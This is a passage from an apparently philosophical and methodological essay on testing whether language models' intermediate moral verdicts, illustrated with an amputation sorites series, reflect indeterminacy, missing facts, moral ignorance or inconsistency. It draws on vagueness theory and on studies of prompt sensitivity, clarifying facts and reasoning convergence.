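Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left some posts unchanged and varied the procedure for answering. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. This affected GPT-4.1 much more (39 percent) than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11 percent). Asking for an explanation first is not only a change of format, because it also gives a model room to reason, but moving the instructions changes only where they appear. Models built to reason at length before answering were also sensitive to these changes.

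They conclude that the procedure matters more than the wording of the story. The procedure clearly matters, but the two effects can't be compared fairly, because the procedure experiment used a sample in which GPT-4.1 had assigned each of four verdicts equally often. "Other at fault", the most stable verdict, makes up a far smaller share of that sample than of the full set of posts. The sample's noise floor is therefore probably higher than the 8.3 percent for the full set.

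The largest change came from giving the models only the post, with no instructions. Their free-form advice did not match the original verdicts 55.0 percent of the time. But another language model sorted the advice into the five verdicts, and this classifier agreed with two human raters on only 47.5 percent and 55.9 percent of replies, while the raters agreed with each other on 67.8 percent. The classifier was much more reliable at the simpler task of deciding whether a reply blamed the narrator. It also labeled 40 percent of the replies that the raters checked as "no verdict", compared with 15 to 19 percent for the raters. It was instructed to use this label for advice that contained no moral judgment, so the label does not necessarily mean that the advising model asked for a missing fact or treated the question as unanswerable.

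All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may be more or less sensitive to wording and procedure. The problem for the amputation test would remain even if they were less sensitive. A tester who finds a 50–50 split with one procedure should repeat the measurement with another before treating the split as the model's response to the case.

### Borderline cases where either answer is acceptable

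The predictions above assume that a model facing an indeterminate question will settle on an intermediate answer. Some philosophers of vagueness would expect it to waver. Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, observes that if something lies on the border between red and orange, you can call it either colour without anyone doubting your eyesight or your grasp of the words. He argues that a competent speaker may give either verdict in a borderline case, though only one in a clear case, and that no case in a sorites series obliges the speaker to withhold both. He lists hesitation and unstable opinion among the ordinary signs that a case is borderline.

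Wright also imagines a man called Hugh, who holds every opinion with complete conviction. Hugh uses vague words much as everyone else does, but in borderline cases he sometimes contradicts what he said before and declares that he was "completely wrong". Wright thinks Hugh understands the words perfectly well. A model that confidently calls the thousand-life amputation permissible in one conversation and impermissible in the next might be like Hugh. It would fail the repetition test even though the case could be exactly the kind of borderline case the tester hoped to detect.

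Diana Raffman reaches a similar view by another route in her book *Unruly Words*. According to Åkerman's review of the book, Raffman thinks that speakers can apply a vague word in several equally good ways. A speaker going along a row of 30 colored patches from blue to green has to stop saying "blue" somewhere, but doesn't have to stop at any particular patch. Åkerman doubts that "this patch is blue" would then have a single truth value in the middle of the row, since it would be true on some ways of applying the word and false on others. Raffman earlier held the more radical view that the boundary itself depends on the speaker's psychology. Åkerman points out in separate work on sorites arguments that a vague word would then apply to different things for different speakers, and for the same speaker at different times.

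Some gaps in a word's meaning don't make people waver. *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule Following* (2005), an earlier paper by Wright, uses the invented word "dommal", whose meaning is fixed only by the rules that all dogs are dommals and only mammals are dommals. Everyone who knows these rules will decline to judge whether a cat is a dommal. But when people are asked whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they don't recognize that there is no verdict to give, and their opinions vary. A question that is indeterminate in the way "dommal" is should therefore produce a steady refusal to answer, while one that is indeterminate in the way "bald" is may produce hesitation or conflicting answers.

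Whether any of this applies to morality is open to dispute. Most of the examples are colors and other features people recognize by sight, and many people would find it strange to say that a surgeon may answer either way when one answer means a woman loses her arm and the other means a thousand people die. On Wright's view, though, someone who judges the amputation permissible has to think that the opposite verdict is false, while they should also admit that they are in no position to claim knowledge. Stephen Schiffer goes further and says that nobody can know either verdict in a borderline case. Wright replies that if people knew this, their habit of giving verdicts in such cases would be irrational.

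### How steady people are

People also change their answers to hard moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants three times, six to eight days apart, about the same acts in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, report that 8 to 20 percent of the participants in that research reversed their answer on whether someone should make the sacrifice.

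In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. For each person and pair, the researchers calculated the percentage of choices that went to the patient the person picked more often. The average was over 99 percent on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 percent on the three that divided people. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59 percent over 20 presentations, so even on the divisive pairs most people were much closer to a settled view than to a coin toss. But individual scores on those pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only five people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

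Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer to go against their usual choice than to stick to it, averaging 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one divisive pair. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by the weights they seemed to give features such as years of life gained.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same pattern in 404 people, who changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They argue that these changes can't be mere random noise because they depend on how difficult each person finds the choice, but random noise would produce that pattern too. If someone weighs the two patients with a small random error each time, the error will rarely change the choice when one patient is far ahead and will often reverse it when they are nearly equal. Their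 better evidence comes from fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in every session. Some people's models changed considerably over time, which suggests they had started to weigh the features differently. For others, the model stayed much the same while their answers to the repeated pairs kept changing. The researchers concede that choices alone seldom reveal why a particular person changed.

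These results give a more realistic standard for language models than perfect consistency. A competent human judge's answers vary very little on easy moral questions and considerably on hard ones, so the same pattern in a model is not by itself a reason to call the model inconsistent.

### Telling acceptable wavering from noise

Seeing the difference requires testing the whole amputation series, not just the middle. A model whose answers vary only because the middle cases are borderline should answer no almost every time at one life and yes almost every time at a billion, under every wording, with its answers starting to vary somewhere in between. An inconsistent model's answers will also vary at the ends, as in the coin-toss case.

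On Raffman's view, the choice of stopping place is arbitrary, so the cause of the variation in the middle matters less. A model swayed by the order of the options there has not necessarily misused "permissible", though the same sensitivity at one life would be an error.

A tester can also check whether the model's answers are consistent within a single conversation. Someone who decides that saving a thousand lives justifies an act should agree that saving two thousand does too, even if they might have set the threshold elsewhere on another day. If the model says yes at a thousand and no at two thousand, it isn't applying a threshold at all. This check needs care because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them merely to stay consistent with the text.

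A verdict can also depend on which neighboring case it is compared with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, which cites Raffman's evidence, speakers will call a 65-year-old "old" when they compare him with someone a day older, and "middle-aged" when they compare him with someone a day younger. A tester could look for the same effect in a model by presenting the thousand-life amputation beside a case with one more life, then beside a case with one fewer. A verdict that shifts with the neighboring case would resemble ordinary human use of a vague word more than random variation does.

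Neither of the language model studies used a series, but MoralChoice allows a rough version of the comparison. Most models were more uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios than about the clear ones, but they were about equally sensitive to wording on both. If acceptable wavering had caused that sensitivity, it should have been concentrated in the ambiguous scenarios, so in those 2023 models it looks more like inconsistency. The Reddit results suggest the opposite, since rewording mattered most for posts on which the models already wavered. However, for the reason given above, some of that pattern would appear even if the edits had no effect.

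Even if a model wavers only in the middle of the series, that would still not establish indeterminacy. Suppose people have to say at a glance whether a jar holds more than a thousand marbles. Nobody will hesitate over a jar of ten or a jar of a million, but for jars close to a thousand their answers will vary between attempts and between wordings, even though each jar holds a definite number of marbles. An epistemicist would say that the amputation series is like this except that nobody can do the counting. A model that is merely ignorant of a moral answer it could have worked out would waver in the same place. Counting the marbles would show that the question about the jar has an answer, but rewording the question would not.

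## Whether added facts settle the verdict

Counting the marbles settles the question about the jar because only a fact was missing. Likewise, if a model gives an intermediate moral verdict because it lacks a fact, supplying that fact should move the verdict toward yes or no. In the missing-consent case, a tester can add a sentence saying the woman agreed to the amputation, or one saying she refused, and ask again in a new conversation. The tester needs both versions because if the verdict moves toward yes in both, uncertainty about her consent is not what kept it in the middle.

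A *resolving fact* is a detail that fills in something the original description left open. In the mid-series and long-argument cases, the description already contains every relevant non-moral fact, so there is no resolving fact to add and the verdict should stay the same. In the coin-toss case, extra text may well change the model's answers, but the changes won't depend on whether the text is relevant.

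### How far the verdict should move

Suppose the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.5 when the description omits consent, 0.95 when the woman agreed and 0.05 when she refused, and considers agreement and refusal equally likely. Without the fact, the entropy of the verdict is 1 bit. With it, the entropy is the same for either answer:

$$H(0.95) = H(0.05) = 0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.322 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

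Learning whether she agreed therefore removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty. More generally, if the missing fact has several possible values, and value *f* has probability $w_f$ and leads to a verdict of $p_f$, the expected reduction is

$$H(p) - \sum_f w_f H(p_f)$$

These numbers match those for the model whose answers flipped between two wordings, so the calculation is evidence of factual ignorance only if the two prompts differ in a morally relevant fact.

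The verdicts should also fit together. If the model is averaging over what it doesn't know, its original verdict should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely it considers each value:

$$p = \sum_f w_f\, p_f$$

If agreement and refusal are equally likely, this gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. But a model may rate agreement to lose a healthy arm as unlikely. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, uncertainty about the missing fact should produce a verdict of 0.14, and a verdict of 0.5 would need another explanation. The tester can ask the model for this probability separately. The check assumes that the model's answers follow its probabilities, so a model that always gives the answer it rates more likely will fail.

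Added facts reduce uncertainty only on average, so an individual fact can leave a model less certain than before. A model that reads that an amputation would save "many people" might assume millions and confidently approve. Adding that the number is a thousand would fill a real gap in the description and move the verdict to somewhere between approval and disapproval.

### Facts that change the case

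A fact can also settle a verdict by changing the case instead of supplying missing information. This is an *altering fact*. If the tester takes the mid-series case and raises the number of lives from a thousand to a billion, the verdict should go from 0.5 to nearly 1. Entropy should then fall by almost a full bit, which is more than it fell when the tester added the fact about consent. But the model already had the number of lives, so the tester has replaced the case with a different one. Every case in the middle of a sorites series has an altering fact available, because a change of this kind can turn it into one of the clear cases at the ends. A tester who looked only at entropy would wrongly conclude that the model had lacked a fact.

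Experiments confirm that models respond to additions that supply no missing fact. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice survey in up to three ways. One spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, for example by adding that it would prevent greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering more vividly. The third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that a gang's hostages became "your family". The rewrites were supposed to leave the available actions and main outcomes unchanged.

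Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, most by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey, people moved by 8 to 12 points. These shifts are much smaller than the 45 points in the consent example, although averages over more than a hundred scenarios may hide some large ones. Models that initially strongly favored following the rules shifted about as much as less decided models, so a shift alone does not indicate that a model lacked a fact. All three rewrites also pushed in the same direction, whereas a test for a missing fact needs two additions that should push in opposite directions, as agreement and refusal do.

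### Telling resolving facts from altering facts

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) provides part of a criterion. It describes an earlier system that asks clarifying questions about moral situations. During training, the system generates possible answers to each question and discards any that contradict the original situation or already follow from it. This filter would keep "She agreed" in the missing-consent case but discard "The operation would save a billion people" in the mid-series case, because that contradicts the stated number of a thousand.

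Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, define clarification more formally for factual questions. In their example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film is clear, but it is not a valid clarification because its answer is not a correct answer to the question about the snake.

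This definition works badly for moral verdicts, which have only two possible answers. If a billion lives are at stake, the answer is a clear yes, but a tester can't tell from the word "yes" that it answers a different question. Tang and colleagues also treat clarifications as equivalent when they lead to the same answer, which would group "she agreed" with "a billion lives are at stake". They concede that a clarification could in theory satisfy their conditions and still have an unrelated meaning. For yes-or-no verdicts this is a practical problem, so a tester has to compare the descriptions as well as the answers.

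For the purposes of this test, an added detail can count as a resolving fact if it meets four conditions:

1. The original description neither implies it nor rules it out.
2. A reader of the original description would have considered both this detail and some alternative to be realistic possibilities.
3. Someone could establish it without taking a position in ethics.
4. It bears on the act itself, and not only on what people think of the act.

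An altering fact is a detail that conflicts with the description or with what readers would assume from it. Whether a sentence resolves or alters a case therefore depends on the original description. "The operation would save a billion people" supplies a missing detail if the original mentioned "many people", but alters the case if the original specified a thousand.

The hostages are a harder example. The detail that they are your family would pass a check for contradictions with the original description. But most readers will have assumed that the hostages were strangers, since anyone describing a threat to your family would normally mention it. A tester can test this assumption by asking people, or the model, who the hostages probably are before revealing the detail. If hardly anyone suggests family, the detail changes the case.

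Suppose instead that a description says an operation would save a thousand people, and the tester adds that it has a 10 percent chance of failing. Some readers will have taken "would save" as a guarantee and will think the case has changed, while others will have allowed for the ordinary risks of surgery and will treat the figure as filling a gap. The distinction between facts that resolve a case and facts that alter it has borderline cases of its own, so it is safer to write the original description so that the question doesn't arise.

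The last two conditions exclude additions that directly help answer the moral question. "The woman has a duty to give up her arm" is a moral claim, so it gives the model part of the answer. "The hospital's ethics board thinks the operation is permissible" is a non-moral fact, but it matters mainly as evidence of the right answer. A model that knew every fact about the operation but had not worked out the answer could reasonably defer to the board, so a change in its verdict would be consistent with moral ignorance.

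### Choosing which fact to add

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models seldom ask for more information when they have to pick a label, so the tester usually has to guess which fact is missing. ClarifyDelphi looks for the question whose possible answers would change the moral verdict most. For each candidate question, one model writes an answer that should strengthen the initial judgment and another that should weaken it. Delphi, an early system for making moral judgments, then assigns probabilities to "good", "ok" and "bad" given each answer. Training rewards questions for which the two sets of probabilities differ most. If the situation is offering someone a cup of coffee, asking who received it is more useful than asking when it happened, because the recipient could be a colleague or a toddler.

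The reward is a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(P) + H(Q)\right]$$

For the two verdicts in the consent example, this is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, which matches the reduction calculated above because agreement and refusal were equally likely. The formula gives both answers the same weight even when one is far-fetched. If there were only a 1 percent chance that the woman had agreed, the original verdict should be about 0.06 and learning the truth would remove about 0.04 bits on average, but the reward would still be 0.71. Almost any moral judgment would flip under some imaginable fact. For example, lying to a friend becomes acceptable if it saves the friend's life. Such a fact can explain an intermediate verdict only if the model assigned it more than a negligible probability.

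People also differ over what to ask. Pyatkin and colleagues had five workers write a clarifying question for each of 6,425 situations, and two or more workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10 percent of the situations. Some of the differences were superficial. For "tipping people decently", three workers used different words to ask about the quality of the service, but another asked whether the person could afford to tip. A tester should therefore try several candidate facts.

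Using a model to write the new versions can also bias the test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, note that a model has to interpret an ambiguous question to rephrase it, so the new wording may already favor one reading. They instead make small mechanical edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or expanding a contraction, and measure how much the answers vary. Averaged over four sets of text and image questions, answers varied more for ambiguous questions than for unambiguous ones 61 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the model and method. Chance is 50 percent, and the best of the older methods reached 57 to 59 percent. For the amputation cases, the tester can avoid the problem by adding one handwritten sentence and leaving the original text unchanged.

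### Clarification experiments on factual questions

The most direct measurements of how clarification affects uncertainty come from factual questions. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, had two older models, Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5, answer each question ten times, and kept the questions on which the answers varied a lot. Another model, o1-mini, read the answers and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, or both. The researchers then generated a clarified version of each question and collected ten new answers. The table gives the fall in entropy after clarification for AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

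| Questions and model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

Clarification consistently reduced uncertainty most when o1-mini had attributed it to ambiguity in the question. But uncertainty from knowledge gaps also fell by a quarter to a half, though the paper's introduction calls this effect small. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to whether the uncertainty came from an ambiguous question or a knowledge gap. For example, a 30 percent fall is typical for knowledge gaps in the second row of the table, but larger than the average for ambiguous questions in the last row.

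Some of the reported fall probably has nothing to do with clarification. The researchers selected questions because ten answers to them happened to vary a lot, so ten new answers to the same unclarified question would tend to vary less. This effect should be similar for all three labels, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. But a tester who selects moral cases for their intermediate verdicts will face the same problem, and should repeat the original question alongside the version with the added fact. Nan and colleagues also acknowledge that there are no known correct labels to compare with o1-mini's diagnoses.

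*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing answers has a more basic weakness. The usual method generates several clarifications of a question, has a model answer each one, and measures how much the answers differ, using the same formula as in the consent example. But the answers also depend on what the model knows. A model that doesn't know enough to distinguish two readings may give the same answer to both, which hides a real ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which suggests an ambiguity that isn't there. When the researchers kept the clarifications fixed and had a smaller model from the same family answer them, the score for detecting ambiguous questions on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 points, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

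An alternative method measures ambiguity without using answers. A model lists possible clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and estimates how likely each group is. The entropy over these groups is the measure of ambiguity. Across three sets of questions, this method averaged 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best method that used answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions about images and databases. On AmbigQA, the best version of each approach scored about the same.

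Interpretations alone would not be enough for moral verdicts. Every description leaves many things open, such as which arm the surgeon takes and what day it is, and most of them make no difference to whether the act is permissible. Counting interpretations would therefore make the mid-series case look ambiguous no matter how carefully someone described it. A tester can use the interpretations to list what the description leaves open, but then has to check the model's verdicts to see which of those gaps affect them.

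### When added facts change nothing

If the tester adds the facts most likely to matter and the verdict does not change, factual ignorance becomes less likely. This result does not favor indeterminacy over moral ignorance, because no added fact would settle either the mid-series case or the long-argument case.

Moral ignorance can hide the importance of a missing fact. Suppose the long-argument case omitted whether the man who needs the arm had lied on his application. His dishonesty matters only near the end of the argument, in deciding whether it releases the other members from their promise. A model answering in one word might say "50 percent" whether it is told that he lied or that he didn't. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the fact is irrelevant. A model's lack of knowledge can similarly hide an ambiguity in a factual question.

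Supplying missing facts does not always settle a model's answer, as Nan and colleagues found with university-level physics and chemistry questions. When a model's answers to a question varied, o1-mini identified a missing concept, and the researchers put a short explanation of it from the web before the question. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions from 30 to 72 percent, but Llama3-8B improved only from 28 to 35 percent. The researchers then inspected 40 questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. All of these questions have determinate answers, so a model can remain uncertain about a determinate question even when it has the facts it needs, because it can't reason from them reliably.

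### Rhetoric and irrelevant text

When a verdict changes after a fact is added, something other than the fact may have caused the change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a model add persuasive remarks to the Reddit posts. Some remarks encouraged blame, for example by having the narrator express guilt, admit to a pattern of such behavior, or report that other people disapproved. Others were meant to excuse the narrator. The table compares these remarks with the surface edit that inserted an irrelevant sentence.

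| Added remark | Verdicts changed | Difference from irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator has behaved this way before | 12.1% | 4.0 points |
| Other people blame the narrator | 11.6% | 3.5 points |
| Narrator feels justified | 11.0% | 2.9 points |
| Other party has behaved badly before | 10.6% | 2.5 points |
| Narrator feels guilty | 10.5% | 2.4 points |
| Other people support the narrator | 9.1% | 1.0 point |
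| Irrelevant sentence | 8.1% | |

Persuasive remarks changed 10.8 percent of verdicts, averaged over all six. The irrelevant sentence changed three quarters as many, and some of those verdicts would have changed without any edit (the noise floor). When a verdict changes after a tester adds a remark, the remark's content is therefore usually not the cause.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Adding reports that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The increase could be a reasonable response to evidence, since friends may know things the post omits, or it could be deference to a majority. A history of similar behavior is closer to a fact that would settle the verdict, because it can bear on how much someone is to blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that the remarks they added mix new evidence with rhetoric.

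Adding self-justification increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The researchers suggest that the models treat self-justification as a sign of low credibility. However, the edit also removed his doubts, and the instructions for this type of edit called for deleting any contrary statement. In another published example, the edit removed the narrator's admission of feeling bad about an outburst. A person without remorse may deserve more blame, so some of these edits changed the case itself as well as how it was presented.

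The three kinds of remark meant to excuse the narrator also moved more verdicts toward blaming the narrator (1,404) than away from it (938). This may be partly because more than half of the original verdicts put all the fault on someone else, so even random changes would tend to add blame. The tester therefore needs to know which way irrelevant text moves verdicts, as well as how often.

The best control for an added fact is an irrelevant, emotionally neutral sentence of about the same length, in the same place. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed morally irrelevant short stories before various cases. The stories were pleasant (a picnic, for example), neutral or unpleasant (a foul smell, for example). In MoralChoice scenarios where one action was clearly better, the unpleasant stories lowered the likelihood that Llama-3.2-3B,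 a small model, would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, was more than 20 points likelier to call everyday actions wrong after an unpleasant story than after no story, and more than 15 points likelier than after a neutral one.

These stories averaged 941 characters, so a single sentence should have less effect. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on the everyday actions or on Reddit posts. Newer models may differ in either direction.

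For the missing-consent case, the tester could add "The woman agreed to the operation", "The woman refused the operation" or "The operation began on a Tuesday", and could also repeat the original question. If consent was the missing fact, the verdict should be close to 0.95 after the agreement, 0.05 after the refusal, and 0.5 after both the Tuesday sentence and the repeated question. Since a refusal is also more unpleasant than an agreement, another control could mention a bad smell in the hospital corridor. If the smell lowers the verdict as much as the refusal does, the drop after the refusal is not evidence that the model was missing a fact about consent.

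## Whether more reasoning settles the verdict

The long-argument case needs no further facts, so a tester can keep the description the same and let the model reason before answering. If the model's immediate answer is "50 percent permissible" but it reaches the same firm verdict whenever it reasons at length, the immediate answer was probably due to moral ignorance.

For this test, the tester should run many separate conversations rather than rely on one long answer. The temperature should be high enough for the model's reasoning to vary, since twenty runs at temperature 0 may be nearly identical. At the end of each run, the tester should ask for a probability for "permissible" and allow the model to reply that the question has no determinate answer. If the model can only say yes or no, a run in which it concluded "undecided" will look like a firm verdict.

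### Four ways the runs can end

The runs may *converge*, with nearly all ending firmly on the same verdict. They may all end in the middle, between yes and no. They may end firmly but on opposite verdicts, or the model may keep switching between yes and no until it reaches its length limit.

We can't tell these outcomes apart from an average over the runs, but it can help to apply the formula that separated uncertainty within a wording from disagreement between wordings, using runs instead of wordings. Which outcome to expect depends on the case and on how well the model reasons.

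| Case | If the model reasons well | If it reasons badly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | Ends in the middle, because the verdict depends on whether she agreed | Firm but opposed verdicts, because different runs assume different facts |
| Long argument | Converges on the correct verdict | Any of the four outcomes, including convergence on a wrong verdict |
| Middle of the series | Ends in the middle, or firm but opposed if either verdict is acceptable | Any of the four outcomes |
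| Coin toss | Converges on "impermissible" | Firm but opposed verdicts, or switching |

Good reasoning makes answers converge in both the long-argument case and the coin-toss case, so convergence does not separate moral ignorance from inconsistency. Rewording the question and asking for quick answers can help tell them apart. In the missing-consent case, the tester can read the transcripts to see whether the model filled in the missing fact, for example by writing "assuming she agreed" before answering with a firm yes.

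The mid-series case is the hardest to interpret. If Wright is correct that a competent speaker may give either verdict in a borderline case, indeterminacy should produce runs that end firmly on opposite sides. But a model that makes mistakes at different steps of the long argument will produce the same pattern.

### Why convergence is better evidence than its absence

If independent runs converge on the same verdict with more reasoning, that counts against indeterminacy, because they have no obvious reason to agree on a question without an answer. Failure to converge is weaker evidence for indeterminacy, since the problem may be too hard for the model.

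An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence from non-convergence is. Suppose a tester thinks a question is equally likely to have a determinate answer or not. Suppose also that the model's runs converge on 40 percent of determinate questions this hard and, through chance or training, on 10 percent of indeterminate ones. Convergence then raises the probability that the question is determinate from 50 percent to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent, while non-convergence raises the probability that it is indeterminate to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

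The asymmetry depends on the model's ability. If a model converges on 95 percent of determinate questions of this difficulty, its failure to converge on a question would raise the probability that the question is indeterminate to about 95 percent. The tester could estimate the model's success rate using problems that have known answers and need about as many steps, such as whether a contract with a dozen interacting clauses permits a sale. But nobody knows how many steps an unsolved moral question needs, so problems of the right length are hard to choose.

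Some evidence suggests that a model's size affects whether it reaches agreement on moral questions. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of language models debate who was at fault in 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum on everyday quarrels. The posts were chosen because commenters disagreed about them most. When Llama 3.1 8B debated three larger models, 28 to 31 percent of the debates ended without agreement after four rounds. With the 70B version, which is about nine times as large, only 8 to 15 percent did. The posts and opponents were the same, so the extra failures came from the smaller model and not from the questions. The smaller model changed its verdict more often than any other model in the study, so it did not fail to reach agreement by sticking to its initial verdicts.

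### Experiments with reasoning models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to the convergence test. Five models were asked to choose between two verdicts on each of 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning mode off and then three times with it on. Reasoning seldom changed a model's majority verdict. It did so on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

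The more relevant result concerns 21 scenarios on which the five models disagreed before reasoning. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. The 5.4 average implies that about 15 of the 21 disagreements had a single dissenter, because a four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four. With reasoning, agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur calls the increase suggestive because it would not stay statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made.

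Part of the improvement may also come from selection. The 21 scenarios were chosen because the models disagreed on them, and that disagreement would tend to shrink on a second try even without reasoning, as with the clarified questions of Nan and colleagues. Likewise, agreement could only fall on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, and it fell on four. A second round with reasoning off would show how much of either change is due to reasoning.

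This experiment measured agreement between models, whereas the convergence test requires agreement between runs of one model. Each model's three verdicts rarely differed, even with reasoning off, so there was little variation for reasoning to remove. Three of the five models also ran at temperature 0. Some models hardly reasoned. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per answer, about a sentence or two, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude's low rate of change is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a twelve-step argument.

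Reasoning did seem to reduce one kind of inconsistency. Madur included ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in someone's demographic details, such as race, age or occupation. With reasoning on, the number of sets with mixed verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. These counts are tiny, but they are consistent with the idea that reasoning can correct a model's verdict in cases like the coin toss.

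Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models on their set of Reddit posts, using three procedures that differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. The models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts between procedures, ranging from 17.2 percent for o3-mini to 22.9 percent for QwQ-32B. Non-reasoning models had changed 22 to 28 percent, so reasoning at length did not make verdicts much more stable. The researchers did not report how often the reasoning models changed verdicts when asked the identical question again, so some of the 19.4 percent may be random variation.

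They also looked for reasoning in which a model re-checked its conclusion, for example by testing it against the stated facts or considering another interpretation. Three of the models revealed their reasoning, and re-checking appeared in 45.8 percent of the transcripts. A model's verdicts agreed across all three procedures 37.9 percent of the time when it re-checked under every procedure, compared with 76.2 percent when it never re-checked.

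When one model re-checked its answer to a post, others usually re-checked theirs too, which suggests that difficult posts cause both the re-checking and the unstable verdicts. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because nearly half of all transcripts contain re-checking. We therefore can't conclude that re-checking itself makes verdicts unstable. The result also doesn't show what makes those posts difficult. A post may leave out an important fact, need a longer argument than the model can manage, or describe a quarrel in which nobody is determinately at fault.

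QwQ-32B comes closest to endless switching. It re-checked often, and the researchers describe it repeatedly interjecting "but wait" and cycling through alternatives without settling on a consistent conclusion. The other models changed their verdicts less often on the same posts, so the switching is at least partly due to how QwQ-32B reasons. A tester who used only that model might wrongly attribute all of the switching to the posts.

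### Switching between moral theories

A model can also switch between moral considerations without changing its verdict. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step drew on each. The theories included utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, and Kantian ethics, which judges it by duties. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time, and stayed the same throughout only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of answers.

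These figures are far from what chance would produce. If each step picked one of the five theories at random, the leading theory would change 80 percent of the time and stay the same throughout in fewer than 1 percent of answers. The leading theory also typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis can count as a switch. In the third step, the model was also instructed to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives".

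The scenarios came from benchmarks with accepted answers, so frequent switching between theories is not a sign of indeterminacy. Switching may even improve accuracy. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8 percent when the models reasoned in steps and could use any theory, and 53.4 percent when they had to keep to one. The long-argument case requires considering a promise, a benefit already received and a fraud, which don't all belong to one theory. A tester should therefore track the provisional verdict from step to step, rather than the kind of consideration the model is discussing.

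Madur also found that turning on reasoning changed the theory a model named as its basis more often than it changed the verdict. This was true of every model, and the named theory changed in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. Some verdicts may stay fixed while the model writes a new justification for them.

Switching between theories may still be a sign that the final verdict is less firm. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of persuasion to challenge each of 20 answers that kept to one theory and 20 that switched. The models reported changing their judgment 68.3 percent of the time when the answer kept to one theory and 88.3 percent when it switched. Both rates are high, so a tester should not assume that a verdict reached by reasoning would survive an objection.

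### Predictable drift

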